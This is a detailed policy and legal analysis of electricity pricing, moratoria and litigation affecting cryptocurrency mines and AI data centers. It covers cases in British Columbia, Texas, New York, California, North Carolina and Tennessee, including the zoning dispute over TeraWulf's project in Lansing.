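The pause applied to two 150-megawatt sites planned by Conifex, a forestry company that wanted to move into computing. Together they would have used more than twice as much electricity as BC Hydro's largest customer site, and almost half the output of Site C, a dam the province was building for about $16 billion.

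Conifex argued that the pause was undue discrimination. Under BC Hydro's tariff, new industrial customers paid for their own connections, and the utility had to serve them only if it could. Conifex said its mines therefore could not impose costs on anyone else, and that the government was turning it away because of how it would use the electricity.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in March 2025. It found that Conifex had assumed an unlimited supply of power. A connection charge pays for the line to the mine, but the extra demand could also force BC Hydro to build or buy new supply, which could raise rates for everyone. The court accepted that mines' enormous, almost constant use of electricity justified treating them differently from other customers.

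A different tariff might have answered this objection, because a utility can charge a new customer for new generation as well as for the wires. According to the Government of British Columbia's *New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line* (2025), BC Hydro already charged industrial customers needing more than 150 megawatts the full cost of the additional generation. Conifex had asked for exactly 150 megawatts at each site, so it apparently would have just avoided the charge.

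The decision is only a partial precedent for other utilities. The judges asked whether the cabinet had read its powers reasonably, which is an easier test to pass than whether it had read them correctly. They also held that the cabinet could act on broader policy grounds than the province's utilities commission could. A utility that refused a customer on its own initiative would not have those broader grounds as a defense. American courts also do not have to follow a Canadian ruling.

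The province renewed the pause for another 18 months in 2024, after passing a law that expressly allowed such rules. In October 2025 it announced that the ban on new mining connections would be permanent. AI projects and other data centers would instead compete for power. BC Hydro would offer 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centers over two years, and would judge the entries partly on jobs and benefits to the province.

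Electricity use alone cannot explain why British Columbia treated AI differently from mining. In May 2024 Conifex told BC Hydro that it now wanted to use its two sites for AI and that the requested connections would stay the same. The government said it excluded mines because of their "disproportionate energy consumption and limited economic benefit," and it seems to have thought that AI would bring more economic benefit.

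Quebec suspended new mining connections in 2019, then introduced higher rates and a cap on the electricity available to miners. A cap lets officials know in advance how many megawatts an industry can use. With higher rates alone, companies decide how much to use, and a high Bitcoin price can bring them back.

### Texas pays miners to switch off

Texas has used prices to attract miners. According to the Congressional Research Service, miners there can sign voluntary agreements to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. They can save money by avoiding peak-time fees, get paid for being ready to switch off, or resell electricity they have already bought.

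Reselling contracted power can be very profitable. Suppose a 50-megawatt mine has a contract for power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the market price jumps to $2 during a heat wave. The mine can sell an hour's electricity for $100,000 after buying it for $1,500, whereas using it for mining would have earned a few thousand dollars.

Critics object that miners collect this money just when other customers face higher costs, as in the winter storm of February 2021 and the heat waves of July 2022 and July 2023. The arrangement does fit cost causation to some extent, because a customer who reliably stops drawing power at peak demand needs less new generation and so costs the system less.

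But the payments make mining more profitable, which gives companies a reason to build more mines. In December 2025 the Texas grid operator was tracking about 20 gigawatts of connection requests from mines, roughly 9% of the large loads in its queue, though many of those projects may never be built. The Texas approach can cut demand during the worst hours of the year, but it doesn't limit the number of mines.

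### The same rates for data centers

State governments are now writing rates for data centers on the principle that New York applied to miners in 2018. Ohio's tariff is one example, and McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026) lists several new laws and orders:

| State | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (HB 2992) | May 2026 | Separate terms and tariffs for data centers with large loads |
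| Tennessee (HB 1847) | May 2026 | No shifting of data centers' grid costs to households |
| Florida (SB 484) | May 2026 | No passing of data center infrastructure costs to other customers |
| New Jersey (A796) | July 2026 | A large-load rate class; data centers can reduce their obligations by paying for other customers' efficiency or storage |
| Pennsylvania (executive order) | August 2026 | Data centers above 25 megawatts pay all the capital costs of the generation and grid upgrades they need |

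Laws like Oklahoma's should help utilities defend these rates, because the legislature has already decided that large data centers need their own terms. Grant County's staff had to argue that miners were a risky class of customer. Utilities will still have to justify the amounts they charge.

None of these pricing rules limits the number of data centers. McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers, thinks Pennsylvania's order could work as a moratorium in many places, but through its requirement that developers get local approval before a state permit. Texas froze new data center connections altogether in August.

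A developer may go ahead even when it has to pay the full cost of its power supply, as a case in Kentucky shows. On August 21, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission approved a contract to supply up to 482 megawatts to TeraWulf, a company that started in Bitcoin mining and now builds AI data centers. The site is a closed aluminum smelter in Hancock County that still has its transmission capacity. According to TeraWulf (2026), the company will pay the market price of its power, plus the cost of delivery and of any equipment built to serve it. It will also post substantial security and pay extra charges to the two local utilities.

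The commission found that the contract protected existing customers and gave TeraWulf no unreasonable advantage. This may be good for households if the security is large enough to cover a failed project. But the contract did not restrain AI, because the state approved a data center with about four times the load of Plattsburgh's entire electric system in 2018. TeraWulf recommended the contract as a model for other states in its statement, which suggests the terms did little to deter it.

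### What a doubled rate does to a 50-megawatt site

A site that draws 50 megawatts, the threshold in Hochul's order, and runs at 95% of that load all year uses about 416,000 megawatt-hours. That electricity costs $12.5 million at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $25 million at 6 cents, which is close to what Chelan County charges miners.

The Congressional Research Service's figures allow an estimate of what a mine of this size would earn. A mine's expected share of newly issued coins equals its share of the network's guesses. If cooling and other overhead add 10% to the machines' electricity use, the site can power about 8,100 Antminer S19 XP Hyd machines, which together make about 2.1 quintillion guesses a second. In March 2026 the whole Bitcoin network made between 840 and 1,600 quintillion a second. At that month's price of about $71,000 each, the newly issued coins are worth $11.7 billion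 a year.

| Guesses per second by the whole network | Mine's yearly revenue | Left after power at 3 cents | Left after power at 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 quintillion | $28.8 million | $16.3 million | $3.9 million |
| 1,220 quintillion (midpoint) | $19.8 million | $7.4 million | –$5.1 million |
| 1,600 quintillion | $15.1 million | $2.6 million | –$9.8 million |

These figures leave out transaction fees, which would add a little revenue, and wages and machines, which would add much more in costs. At the midpoint, the mine stops covering its power bill at about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Grant County's 7.9 cents, the bill would be about $33 million, more than the mine earns in any of the three cases. A mine with more efficient machines could pay a higher rate, and so could any mine if Bitcoin's price rose, so a rate that closes a mine one year may be affordable the next.

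An AI data center on the same connection costs much more. TeraWulf expects to spend $10 million to $12 million on construction for each megawatt of computing load, not counting the chips its customers install. If two-thirds of the 50 megawatts reaches the computers, the building and its equipment cost at least $330 million.

If the chips and servers cost twice as much as the building, which is probably an underestimate for the newest hardware, and the owner replaces them every five years, they cost $132 million a year. Spreading the building's cost over 20 years adds $16.5 million a year, and electricity at 3 cents adds another $12.5 million, for a total of $161 million. Doubling the electricity rate raises that total by about 8%. The increase would be smaller at a more efficient site that fitted more chips onto the same connection.

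An 8% increase might persuade a developer to choose a different utility, especially if the two sites were otherwise similar, but it is unlikely to make the developer give up on building. To raise the yearly cost by half, the utility would have to add about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than six times the increase in this example. Few utilities could show that serving a data center costs that much more, and without such evidence the rate could be challenged as unreasonable. A government that wants fewer AI data centers, and not just fairer bills, would need to directly limit the megawatts they can receive, as British Columbia has done.

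## Do moratoria survive in court?

British Columbia's courts let the province turn away new cryptocurrency mines because its cabinet had wide power over energy policy. American towns and counties have much less power, and in 2026 developers began suing them over data center moratoria. Several of those moratoria are already no longer in force or no longer cover their main target. Where the reasons are public, officials had made mistakes about state law. One county had no zoning power, and another passed an emergency ordinance without naming the emergency. Constitutional objections are harder to win, though they sound more serious.

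### Does the town or county have the power?

An American town or county has only the powers that its state gives it, so the simplest legal challenge to a moratorium is that the state never gave the local government the power to impose one. The leading New York case is about gas drilling. Two upstate towns, Dryden and Middlefield, amended their zoning to ban drilling, although a state law expressly overrode local laws "relating to the regulation" of the oil and gas industry. In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), the state's highest court upheld both bans, 5 to 2. The majority read the state law as covering how companies drill, which left towns free to decide whether and where they may drill. The dissenters thought the towns were using zoning to regulate the industry.

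If a New York town may zone out gas drilling despite a law like that, it can probably zone out crypto mines and data centers too. But the towns in *Wallach* had adopted permanent zoning, and a moratorium usually comes before the zoning exists. New York courts have expected a government to show a pressing need for a moratorium and to work on the problem while it lasts. In *Jeffrey v. Ryan* (2012), a trial judge struck down Binghamton's two-year ban on gas drilling. The judge saw no urgent need for the city to act, because the state was not yet issuing the permits that drillers needed.

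Governor Kathy Hochul's 2026 order on data centers could expose local moratoria to the same argument. A town will find it harder to argue that it must act urgently on a 100-megawatt data center while the state is withholding the project's permits. The town could answer that the order does not cover smaller sites or sites that need no state environmental permit. Plattsburgh's draft law, which applies from 300 kilowatts, would cover many sites of both kinds. In any case, one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

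Texas counties, unlike cities, generally cannot zone land. In May 2026, rural Hill County in North Texas adopted a moratorium of up to a year, apparently the first by a county in the state. RCM Hill, a company planning a 1,235-megawatt project there, sued in federal court on May 27. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company accused the county judge, who heads the county's governing board, and two commissioners of casting votes that exceeded their legal powers. It demanded $100 million.

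The commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously on June 4 and adopted a checklist for developers instead. County Judge Shane Brassell told the Texas Tribune (2026) that he still considered the pause a success and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground. RCM Hill dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a survey of these cases by the law firm WilmerHale. The case ended without a ruling and set no precedent, but a claim of that size can still end a rural county's moratorium.

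### Imperial County did not name the threat

Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a county board freeze a land use immediately, without the usual zoning procedure, by a four-fifths vote. The freeze lasts 45 days, and the board can extend it. The board must state in writing that the public faces a "current and immediate threat" to its health, safety or welfare, and that approving permits for the use would cause that threat.

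Imperial County's supervisors used this procedure in June 2026, when they voted unanimously to pause pending and future data centers and set up a committee to recommend rules by January 2027 (inewsource, 2026). In July they extended the pause to a full year. Staff could still process applications but could not approve them (inewsource, 2026). Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, which wants to build what would be the state's largest data center, went to court. In its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief*, the company argued that California does not let a county freeze a use of land "whenever it wishes."

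Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled for the company on August 21, in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026). He found two faults in the June ordinance:

- It stated that new permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules the county was considering. The statute requires a finding that the permits would result in a threat to the public, which is a stronger claim about a different thing.
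- It mentioned "concerns regarding adverse effects" near homes and schools but never identified the effects.

The July extension was stronger because the supervisors had changed "may" to "would" and had found that several applications were pending and approvals were imminent. Jones accepted all of this. But the extension still referred only to "concerns" and "potential harms," and he held that a conflict with rules the county might later adopt does not in itself endanger anyone.

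He compared two earlier California cases. Huntington Park had frozen new charter schools because people were asking about opening them and the city wanted time to write rules, but an appeals court found no immediate threat. Sutter County had made a stronger case, because its board had explained that development agreements were about to take effect and could radically change the county before voters could act.

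Jones wrote that if the ordinance had stated facts showing how the approvals would cause harm, he would not have weighed them or checked whether they were true. A few specific paragraphs about generator noise or water use might therefore have saved the moratorium. The local television station KYMA described the ruling more broadly, reporting that the county had not provided enough evidence of a threat (Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

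The county accepted the decision and announced on August 31 that it was drafting a new moratorium to address the court's points (Imperial County (2026)). It was still working on the draft three weeks later. Jones had not ruled on the company's other arguments, including its claim that the moratorium improperly targeted its project. He also refused to order the county to process the applications in any particular way.

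The company gained less from the ruling than it might seem, because a different judge, L. Brooks Anderholt, overturned the county's approval of the project soon afterward. Anderholt found that officials had illegally shielded the proposed complex of nearly a million square feet from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). That review could easily take longer than the one-year moratorium would have.

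### Chatham County and the project that was already under way

A developer with a vested right can build despite a moratorium, but states differ on when that right begins. In New York, the developer needs a valid permit and must have done substantial work and spent substantial money under it. The leading case is *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), in which a town revoked a building permit after neighbors objected to an industrial building. The state's highest court upheld damages of more than $5 million against the town. In 2026, Orangetown exempted DataBank's second site from its data center moratorium, though it probably did not have to, because a developer whose plans are still under review usually has no vested right.

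North Carolina protects developers earlier. A statute gives rights to development permit holders, and applicants can generally choose the rules that were in force when they applied. Both protections came up when Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mines in February 2026. ECO TIP West, a land company, was planning a roughly 750-megawatt data center there, partly for mining.

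ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), filed that April, gives the company's account. Its land was zoned for heavy industry, which allowed data processing by right, meaning without special approval, if the site had public water and sewers. On October 29, 2025, the company's lawyer asked the county to confirm this by 5:30 that afternoon, saying the project would otherwise lose its place in Duke Energy's queue for electricity. The county issued a numbered zoning document the same day and confirmed the by-right use the next day.

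On January 20, the commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. The county manager told them it would not affect any active project, although he had known about the company's project since October. They adopted the moratorium unanimously 22 days later, after the company told them it had already spent more than $11 million.

ECO TIP West argued that the project was exempt and that the moratorium was invalid in any case. North Carolina requires a local government to put four things in writing when it adopts a moratorium:

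- the problem, the alternatives it considered, and why they were inadequate;
- the approvals it is halting, and how that will help;
- an end date, and why the pause needs to last that long;
- a schedule of the work it will do in the meantime.

The ordinance addressed alternatives in a single sentence, which stated that the county had looked for other solutions "but found none." The company also pointed out that the county was worried about water and electricity but regulated neither. The company had a weaker case on the length of the pause. Staff had allotted four months for study and six to eight for changing the zoning. The company replied that the county could legally change its zoning in under 90 days, but that covers only the procedure and leaves no time for research.

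The county could question the vested right too. The company began spending in 2022, and the zoning document came only 15 weeks before the moratorium, so most of the $11 million cannot have depended on that document. The company also relied on earlier permits and on the county's 2018 rezoning. The county could also argue that a letter answering a zoning question is not a permit to build.

A North Carolina state judge sided with the data center developer ECO TIP West over a one-year moratorium. The headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes an exemption for one developer, but the article's summary describes the judge as rejecting the moratorium. If the ruling only exempts ECO TIP West, the moratorium would still bind other developers.

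In late October, Chatham County leaders joined environmental activists in calling for a statewide moratorium. Organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county in North Carolina to do so (Taylor 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The legislature would not have to follow the procedure it set for counties, though developers with vested rights could still sue.

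### Due process and equal protection

A developer can also argue that a moratorium violates the constitutional guarantee of due process because it is arbitrary, or of equal protection because it singles out one business without good reason. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports federal suits across the country that make the due process claim.

Courts rarely accept either argument against ordinary economic regulation. Under the rational-basis test, a law survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate public purpose. The Supreme Court took this approach to zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), when it let a Cleveland suburb bar industry from land that its owner had hoped to sell for factories. Noise, water use and electricity bills are legitimate concerns, so a moratorium on crypto mines or data centers should usually survive.

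Developers have one encouraging precedent in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities but not for apartment houses or hospitals. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had acted out of prejudice and the neighbors' fears. A mining company could try to show that a county likewise acted only out of dislike.

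ExoticRidge, a Kentucky crypto mining company, is making this kind of argument against Hawkins County, Tennessee, which banned mines and data centers in late 2025 with no end date. In its federal complaint, ExoticRidge (2026) argued that the county, a self-described "Constitutional Sanctuary County," had banned an entire industry because some residents did not want it. The company's lawyers, from the Beacon Center, a conservative think tank, also argue that the county allows other industrial uses while prohibiting this one (Citizen Tribune's *Hawkins County sued over crypto mining ban*).

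The planned eight-megawatt mine is small and would stand beside a plant that separates natural gas into its components. According to the Beacon Center, the plant already burns off its surplus ethane through a 45-foot pipe, and ExoticRidge would use that gas to generate electricity. If so, the mine would add little to air pollution, and noise would be the county's best reason for stopping it. The county told the court that residents did not want to live beside "a gas-burning computer farm," according to the Tennessee Lookout.

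Hawkins County has no zoning code and relied instead on a state law, the County Powers Act, so the company can also question whether the county had the authority to impose a ban. The county's own lawyers have advised the commission to add language explaining what it did and why (SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit*). The advice makes sense after Imperial County's defeat, although a court might discount reasons that officials give after being sued.

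Developers can also lose before a court considers whether a moratorium is reasonable. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a data center developer's suit against a moratorium partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). A due process claim of this kind requires a property interest, and owners, tenants and companies with an option to buy have different rights, so a plaintiff has to say which it is. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may correct the complaint and refile.

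### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the property's use severely enough. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered moratoria that had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while a planning agency wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time.

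The court disagreed, 6 to 3. Courts must judge a temporary halt against the whole life of the property, which regains its value when the halt ends. Otherwise, governments would owe money for ordinary permit delays and might rush their planning to avoid paying. Courts should instead weigh the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which are the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Still, the majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

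Suppose a site is worth $20 million to a data center developer and $5 million to a warehouse company. At 8% interest, a one-year pause that delays the sale costs the owner about $1.6 million, or 8% of the land's value. A permanent ban on data centers would cost $15 million, or 75%. Even that only matches the loss claimed by the owner in *Euclid*, who said zoning had cut the land's value from $10,000 an acre to $2,500.

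Takings claims against mining moratoria would be even weaker, because the owners could usually keep mining. North Tonawanda's pause will have lasted three years by July 2027, longer than Lake Tahoe's, but Digihost can keep running its mine there throughout. A moratorium with no end date would be harder to defend under *Tahoe-Sierra*, because the decision's reasoning depends on the halt being temporary.

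### Interstate commerce and federal energy law

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct it. A law that openly favors local companies almost always fails. Under the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost that case because its order to pack cantaloupes inside the state would have forced a grower to build a $200,000 packing plant for little public benefit.

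The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The producers said the rule would force farmers across the country to rebuild their barns. The court voted 5 to 4 to uphold the dismissal of their suit. The justices disagreed about how much of the *Pike* test should remain, but most kept some version of it.

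A moratorium on cryptocurrency mines or data centers applies equally to local and out-of-state companies and does not regulate how they operate elsewhere. Companies can also build in another state, which makes a local moratorium less effective but easier to defend in court, because the burden on interstate commerce is small. The judge in the Grant County, Washington, case rejected the miners' commerce claim for similar reasons.

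Officials could still lose in court if they try to keep cheap electricity for their own residents by blocking its sale to other states. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from restricting exports of hydropower. Plattsburgh instead refused power to new customers inside the city.

The remaining ground for challenging a moratorium is federal energy law. The Federal Power Act puts wholesale electricity sales under federal control, and in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed one power plant a price different from the one set in the federally supervised market. A zoning pause does not set wholesale prices. A state order about who may connect to high-voltage transmission lines would come closer to regulating what federal law controls.

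The most useful precedent may be California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, which applied until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because it accepted that California was worried about cost. The reason a state gives for a moratorium can therefore decide whether the moratorium survives. If Congress ever gave the federal government sole authority over AI safety, a state moratorium justified by electricity bills would be more likely to survive than one justified by dangerous models.

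The law firm WilmerHale expects developers to bring equal protection, takings and free speech claims, as well as claims under the Commerce Clause and the Federal Power Act. Miners have already tried several of these arguments, though mostly against rates and permit decisions. No company appears to have sued over New York's 2022 moratorium or Plattsburgh's 2018 moratorium.

| Ground | Mining restrictions | Data center moratoria in 2026 |
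|---|---|---|
| No authority | A judge upheld New York's power to refuse Greenidge a permit on climate grounds; ExoticRidge disputes Hawkins County's power | Hill County repealed its moratorium after a suit |
| Missing findings or steps | Greenidge won because the state skipped a required assessment | Imperial County lost; ECO TIP West made this claim in Chatham County |
| Vested rights | No known ruling | A judge exempted ECO TIP West |
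| Due process or equal protection | Grant County's miners lost on due process; ExoticRidge raises both | A judge dismissed a Tennessee suit without prejudice |
| Takings | Grant County's miners lost a similar claim about confiscatory rates | No known ruling |
| Interstate commerce | Grant County's miners lost | No known ruling |
| Federal energy law | Grant County's miners had no right to sue | No known ruling |

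### What the losing moratoria had in common

Legal advice can end or block a moratorium before anyone sues. In Logan County, Illinois, the county board approved a 12-month pause in May 2026. By early July the state's attorney, an elected prosecutor who also advises the county, had declared it invalid (Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Although this was not a court ruling, it allowed officials to consider a $5 billion project near the village of Latham by Hut 8, a mining company that now builds data centers. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed in the fall after the county attorney warned of lawsuits (Laissle (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

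The four moratoria that failed in Hill, Imperial, Chatham and Logan all came from counties, which in many states have weaker powers over land than cities do. In each county a large project was already planned, so a company with a lot of money at stake had a reason to fight. In Chatham and Imperial, the zoning also already allowed data centers by right. A council that acts before any developer arrives faces neither problem.

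Officials in Imperial and Chatham also wrote down very little, describing data centers in general terms and giving the need to study them as the main reason for stopping them. Grant County's utility had defined the risks it was charging miners for, and courts upheld its rate. New York's written record for refusing Greenidge's permit had a gap much like Imperial's.

A county can fix poor findings by adopting a better ordinance, as Imperial County is trying to do. But better drafting would not have given Hill County the power to zone, and it cannot take away a vested right. Chatham might have avoided its lawsuit by exempting the one project its staff already knew about, but that would have allowed the largest data center in question to proceed.

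These cases are also a tiny share of the more than 500 data center restrictions that local governments adopted in 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* reported that only "a few" developers had sued. Companies probably sue where the moratorium is weakest and the site is most valuable, so the court record makes moratoria look weaker than most are.

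### Can a governor freeze permits by executive order?

New York's mining moratorium was a statute, while Governor Hochul imposed the state's data center pause by order. Nobody doubts that the legislature could order such a pause, but it is unclear whether the governor may do so alone. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, a July 2026 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists this question first among the order's unsettled legal issues.

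New York's courts let a governor direct how agencies carry out existing law, but not make new law. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), the state's highest court struck down an order that made thousands of state employees disclose their finances, because it went well beyond what the legislature had required. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the same court upheld an order that had state offices help people register to vote, because the legislature already had a policy of encouraging registration.

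Hochul's defenders can say her order is closer to the second case. State law already requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to study environmental harm before it approves projects, and the order covers only approvals the department has discretion to refuse. The Climate Act also requires agencies to consider emissions. Columbia's Sabin Center made a similar argument about mining permits in 2022.

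New York has also paused permits for an industry before. In December 2010 Governor David Paterson vetoed a short moratorium on gas drilling that the legislature had passed, and instead ordered the state to withhold permits for the most intensive kind of drilling until it finished an environmental study. The pause continued under his successor until the state decided to ban that drilling in 2014. In July of that year a judge dismissed two lawsuits over the delay, finding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. One plaintiff was the bankruptcy trustee of Norse Energy, the driller that had just lost to Dryden. The order therefore lasted for years without a court ruling on whether it was lawful.

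A developer with a finished application would have a better chance of getting a ruling. New York's Uniform Procedures Act sets deadlines for the department's permit decisions, and if the department misses one, the applicant can demand an answer and may eventually receive the permit by default. A governor cannot normally suspend a statute outside a declared emergency. The department could reply that an application is not complete, and the deadline has not started, until the project's environmental review is far enough along. That reply would not work for applications it had already accepted as complete, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks those projects may be in a different legal position.

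Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the order is really a regulation issued without the public notice and comment that formal rulemaking requires. New York's rulemaking law does not apply to the governor, but it does apply to the department holding the applications, and a fixed 50-megawatt threshold for every applicant looks much like a rule.

The legislature's data center bill could help either side. Hochul can argue that both chambers wanted a pause, and a stricter one than hers. An opponent can argue that legislators would not have needed a bill if the governor already had the power, and that a bill she has not signed is not law. If she signs it, the argument about her authority will matter much less, because the one-year pause will then rest on a statute.

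Davis Wright Tremaine was unsure in July whether anyone would sue over New York's order. WilmerHale's later survey covers suits in Texas, North Carolina and California but none against the order. A developer has limited reason to sue, since winning would only force the department to decide, and it could still refuse. The question may reach court sooner in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott has also paused data center approvals, but Tom's Hardware reported in August that it was unclear whether developers would sue.

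## Can operators escape by changing use, label or location?

Operators may escape even a legally sound moratorium by switching to a use it does not cover, persuading officials that their project belongs in a permitted category, or building elsewhere. Mining companies have done all three, though often for reasons unrelated to any restriction. Many turned to AI, for example, because it pays better.

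### Mines that became AI data centers

Core Scientific, one of the largest American mining companies, came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it signed 12-year contracts to host about 200 megawatts of computing for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It expected the contracts to bring in more than $3.5 billion in revenue. By February 2025 they covered about 590 megawatts, and the expected revenue was $10.2 billion.

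TeraWulf made the same move in New York. It had been mining at Lake Mariner, the site of a closed coal plant in Somerset, on Lake Ontario. In August 2025 it signed ten-year agreements with Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, covering more than 360 megawatts of computing load and worth about $6.7 billion. Google guaranteed part of what Fluidstack owed and received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

These AI contracts are worth roughly $1.4 million to $1.9 million a year for each megawatt that reaches the computers. At March 2026 prices, a mine might earn $400,000 a year for each megawatt of its grid connection. If a third of an AI site's power goes to cooling and other overhead, the AI contracts still bring in two to three times as much per megawatt of grid connection, and the tenant supplies the chips. A miner with a large connection therefore has good reason to convert to AI hosting even where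 mining is unrestricted.

Converting a site to AI also exempts it from any rule that covers only proof-of-work mining, such as New York's 2022 moratorium. If the owner of an idle gas plant had applied for an air permit in 2023 to power AI chips, the moratorium would not have covered the application, even if the turbines, fuel and emissions were identical to those of a mine. Anna Kelles's 2025 bill to revive the moratorium had the same gap.

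British Columbia deliberately left a similar opening when it banned new cryptocurrency mining connections but let AI projects compete for power. Conifex had already asked to use its two sites for AI.

The Climate Act counts a plant's emissions the same whether its electricity runs mining machines or AI chips, so operators cannot escape it by switching from one to the other.

Since 2026, converting a mine to AI has also become a less effective way to avoid restrictions, because so many new rules cover data centers. The conversion often requires a new building, generators or a larger power connection, and therefore a permit that the mine did not need. Digihost ran into this problem in North Tonawanda, where the city had defined data processing centers broadly enough to include AI. Converting was easiest before 2026, when several governments restricted mining but few had considered AI.

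### Lansing and the meaning of "general processing"

TeraWulf's next New York project was a new data center rather than a converted mine. In August 2025 the company announced plans for the site of the Cayuga power station, a coal plant in the town of Lansing that closed in 2019. Earls and Kreps (2025), in *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus*, put the first phase at 138 megawatts and the full plan at 400. They also noted that the site would do no bitcoin mining, so a rule about mining would not have applied.

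Lansing's zoning code lists the uses that each district allows and prohibits everything else. It does not mention data centers. The company argued that its project fit one of three uses allowed on industrial land: a scientific research laboratory, a warehouse for goods, or "general processing." The town's code enforcement officer rejected all three in letters dated October 23 and November 10, 2025.

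The town board was meanwhile considering a year-long moratorium on most large developments while consultants rewrote the zoning. On November 5 it voted 3–2 to keep the proposal alive. TeraWulf's lawyers had called on the board to drop it and on two members, Supervisor Ruth Groff and Joseph Wetmore, to resign, according to WSKG's *Lansing Town Board withdraws moratorium* (2025). On November 19 all four members present voted without discussion to withdraw it. The resolution reserved the right to propose another moratorium later. Tompkins Weekly could not establish what had changed the members' minds (*Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*).

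The code officer's refusal still blocked the project for another month. On December 22 the zoning board of appeals, a separate body that hears disputes over the code, voted on the company's three labels. It rejected the laboratory label 4–1 and the warehouse label 3–2, but accepted "general processing" 3–2. The board reasoned that the code does not define the phrase and that the word "general" broadens it, so it covers "anything that can be processed as a business." The company could then go straight to the planning board without a use variance, which is special permission for a prohibited use.

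Two local groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, sued in January 2026. In their *Verified Petition* (2026), they point out that the code lists "general processing" only alongside "light manufacturing and assembly" and elsewhere treats processing as something a manufacturer does to materials, goods or products. They argue that, on the zoning board's reading, a bank, a funeral home or a landfill would also be general processing.

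They also accuse the board's chairman, who cast the deciding vote, of bias. He had emailed the town supervisor in September that he "personally hope[d]" the data center would be approved. They say the board rushed to finish within twelve days because its membership was due to change on January 1. Only four of the 43 people who spoke at the hearing supported the company.

The textual argument seems strong, since the code groups the phrase with factory work and already contained it in 1998, when its drafters were not thinking of large data centers. But New York courts usually resolve an ambiguous zoning term in the landowner's favor. The chairman could also point to resolutions from 2019 and 2020 in which the town supported a data center on that site. He told the meeting that everyone he had spoken to treated it as an accepted use. If so, the company was relying on a common local assumption,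 and "evasion" is too strong a word.

A Tompkins County judge let the lawsuit proceed in spring 2026, according to 607NewsNow's *Court rules lawsuit against TeraWulf, Lansing ZBA can move forward*. The zoning board and TeraWulf were due to respond the same month. No ruling on the meaning of "general processing" appears to have followed, and the project has meanwhile been before the planning board.

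Governor Hochul's July order then led the town board to reopen the question. The order does not stop a town's own review, so Lansing faced spending money and staff time reviewing plans that new state rules might change. *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026) reported that the board asked its attorney on September 29 to draft a ban.

The draft closes the gap that TeraWulf used. It defines data centers and cryptocurrency mines and leaves both off the list of allowed uses. According to *Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026), the draft also limits "general processing" to the physical treatment of materials and products. This narrower wording could help TeraWulf in the lawsuit, because the company can argue that the town would not need to narrow the phrase if it had never covered data centers.

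On November 18 the board voted 3–2 for the ban. The two opponents, Judy Drake and Christine Montague, wanted a temporary pause and more work on regulation, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban*. Under state law, if the owners of at least 20% of the affected land protest in writing, approval requires three-fourths of the board, or four votes in Lansing. A TeraWulf representative submitted such a protest the evening before the vote.

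If the protest is valid, the ban and the new definition both fail. "General processing" would then keep the meaning the zoning board gave it, unless the court overturns the board's decision. If the protest is invalid, TeraWulf has no building permit and would struggle to claim a vested right, though its chief executive has argued that it invested heavily under the existing rules.

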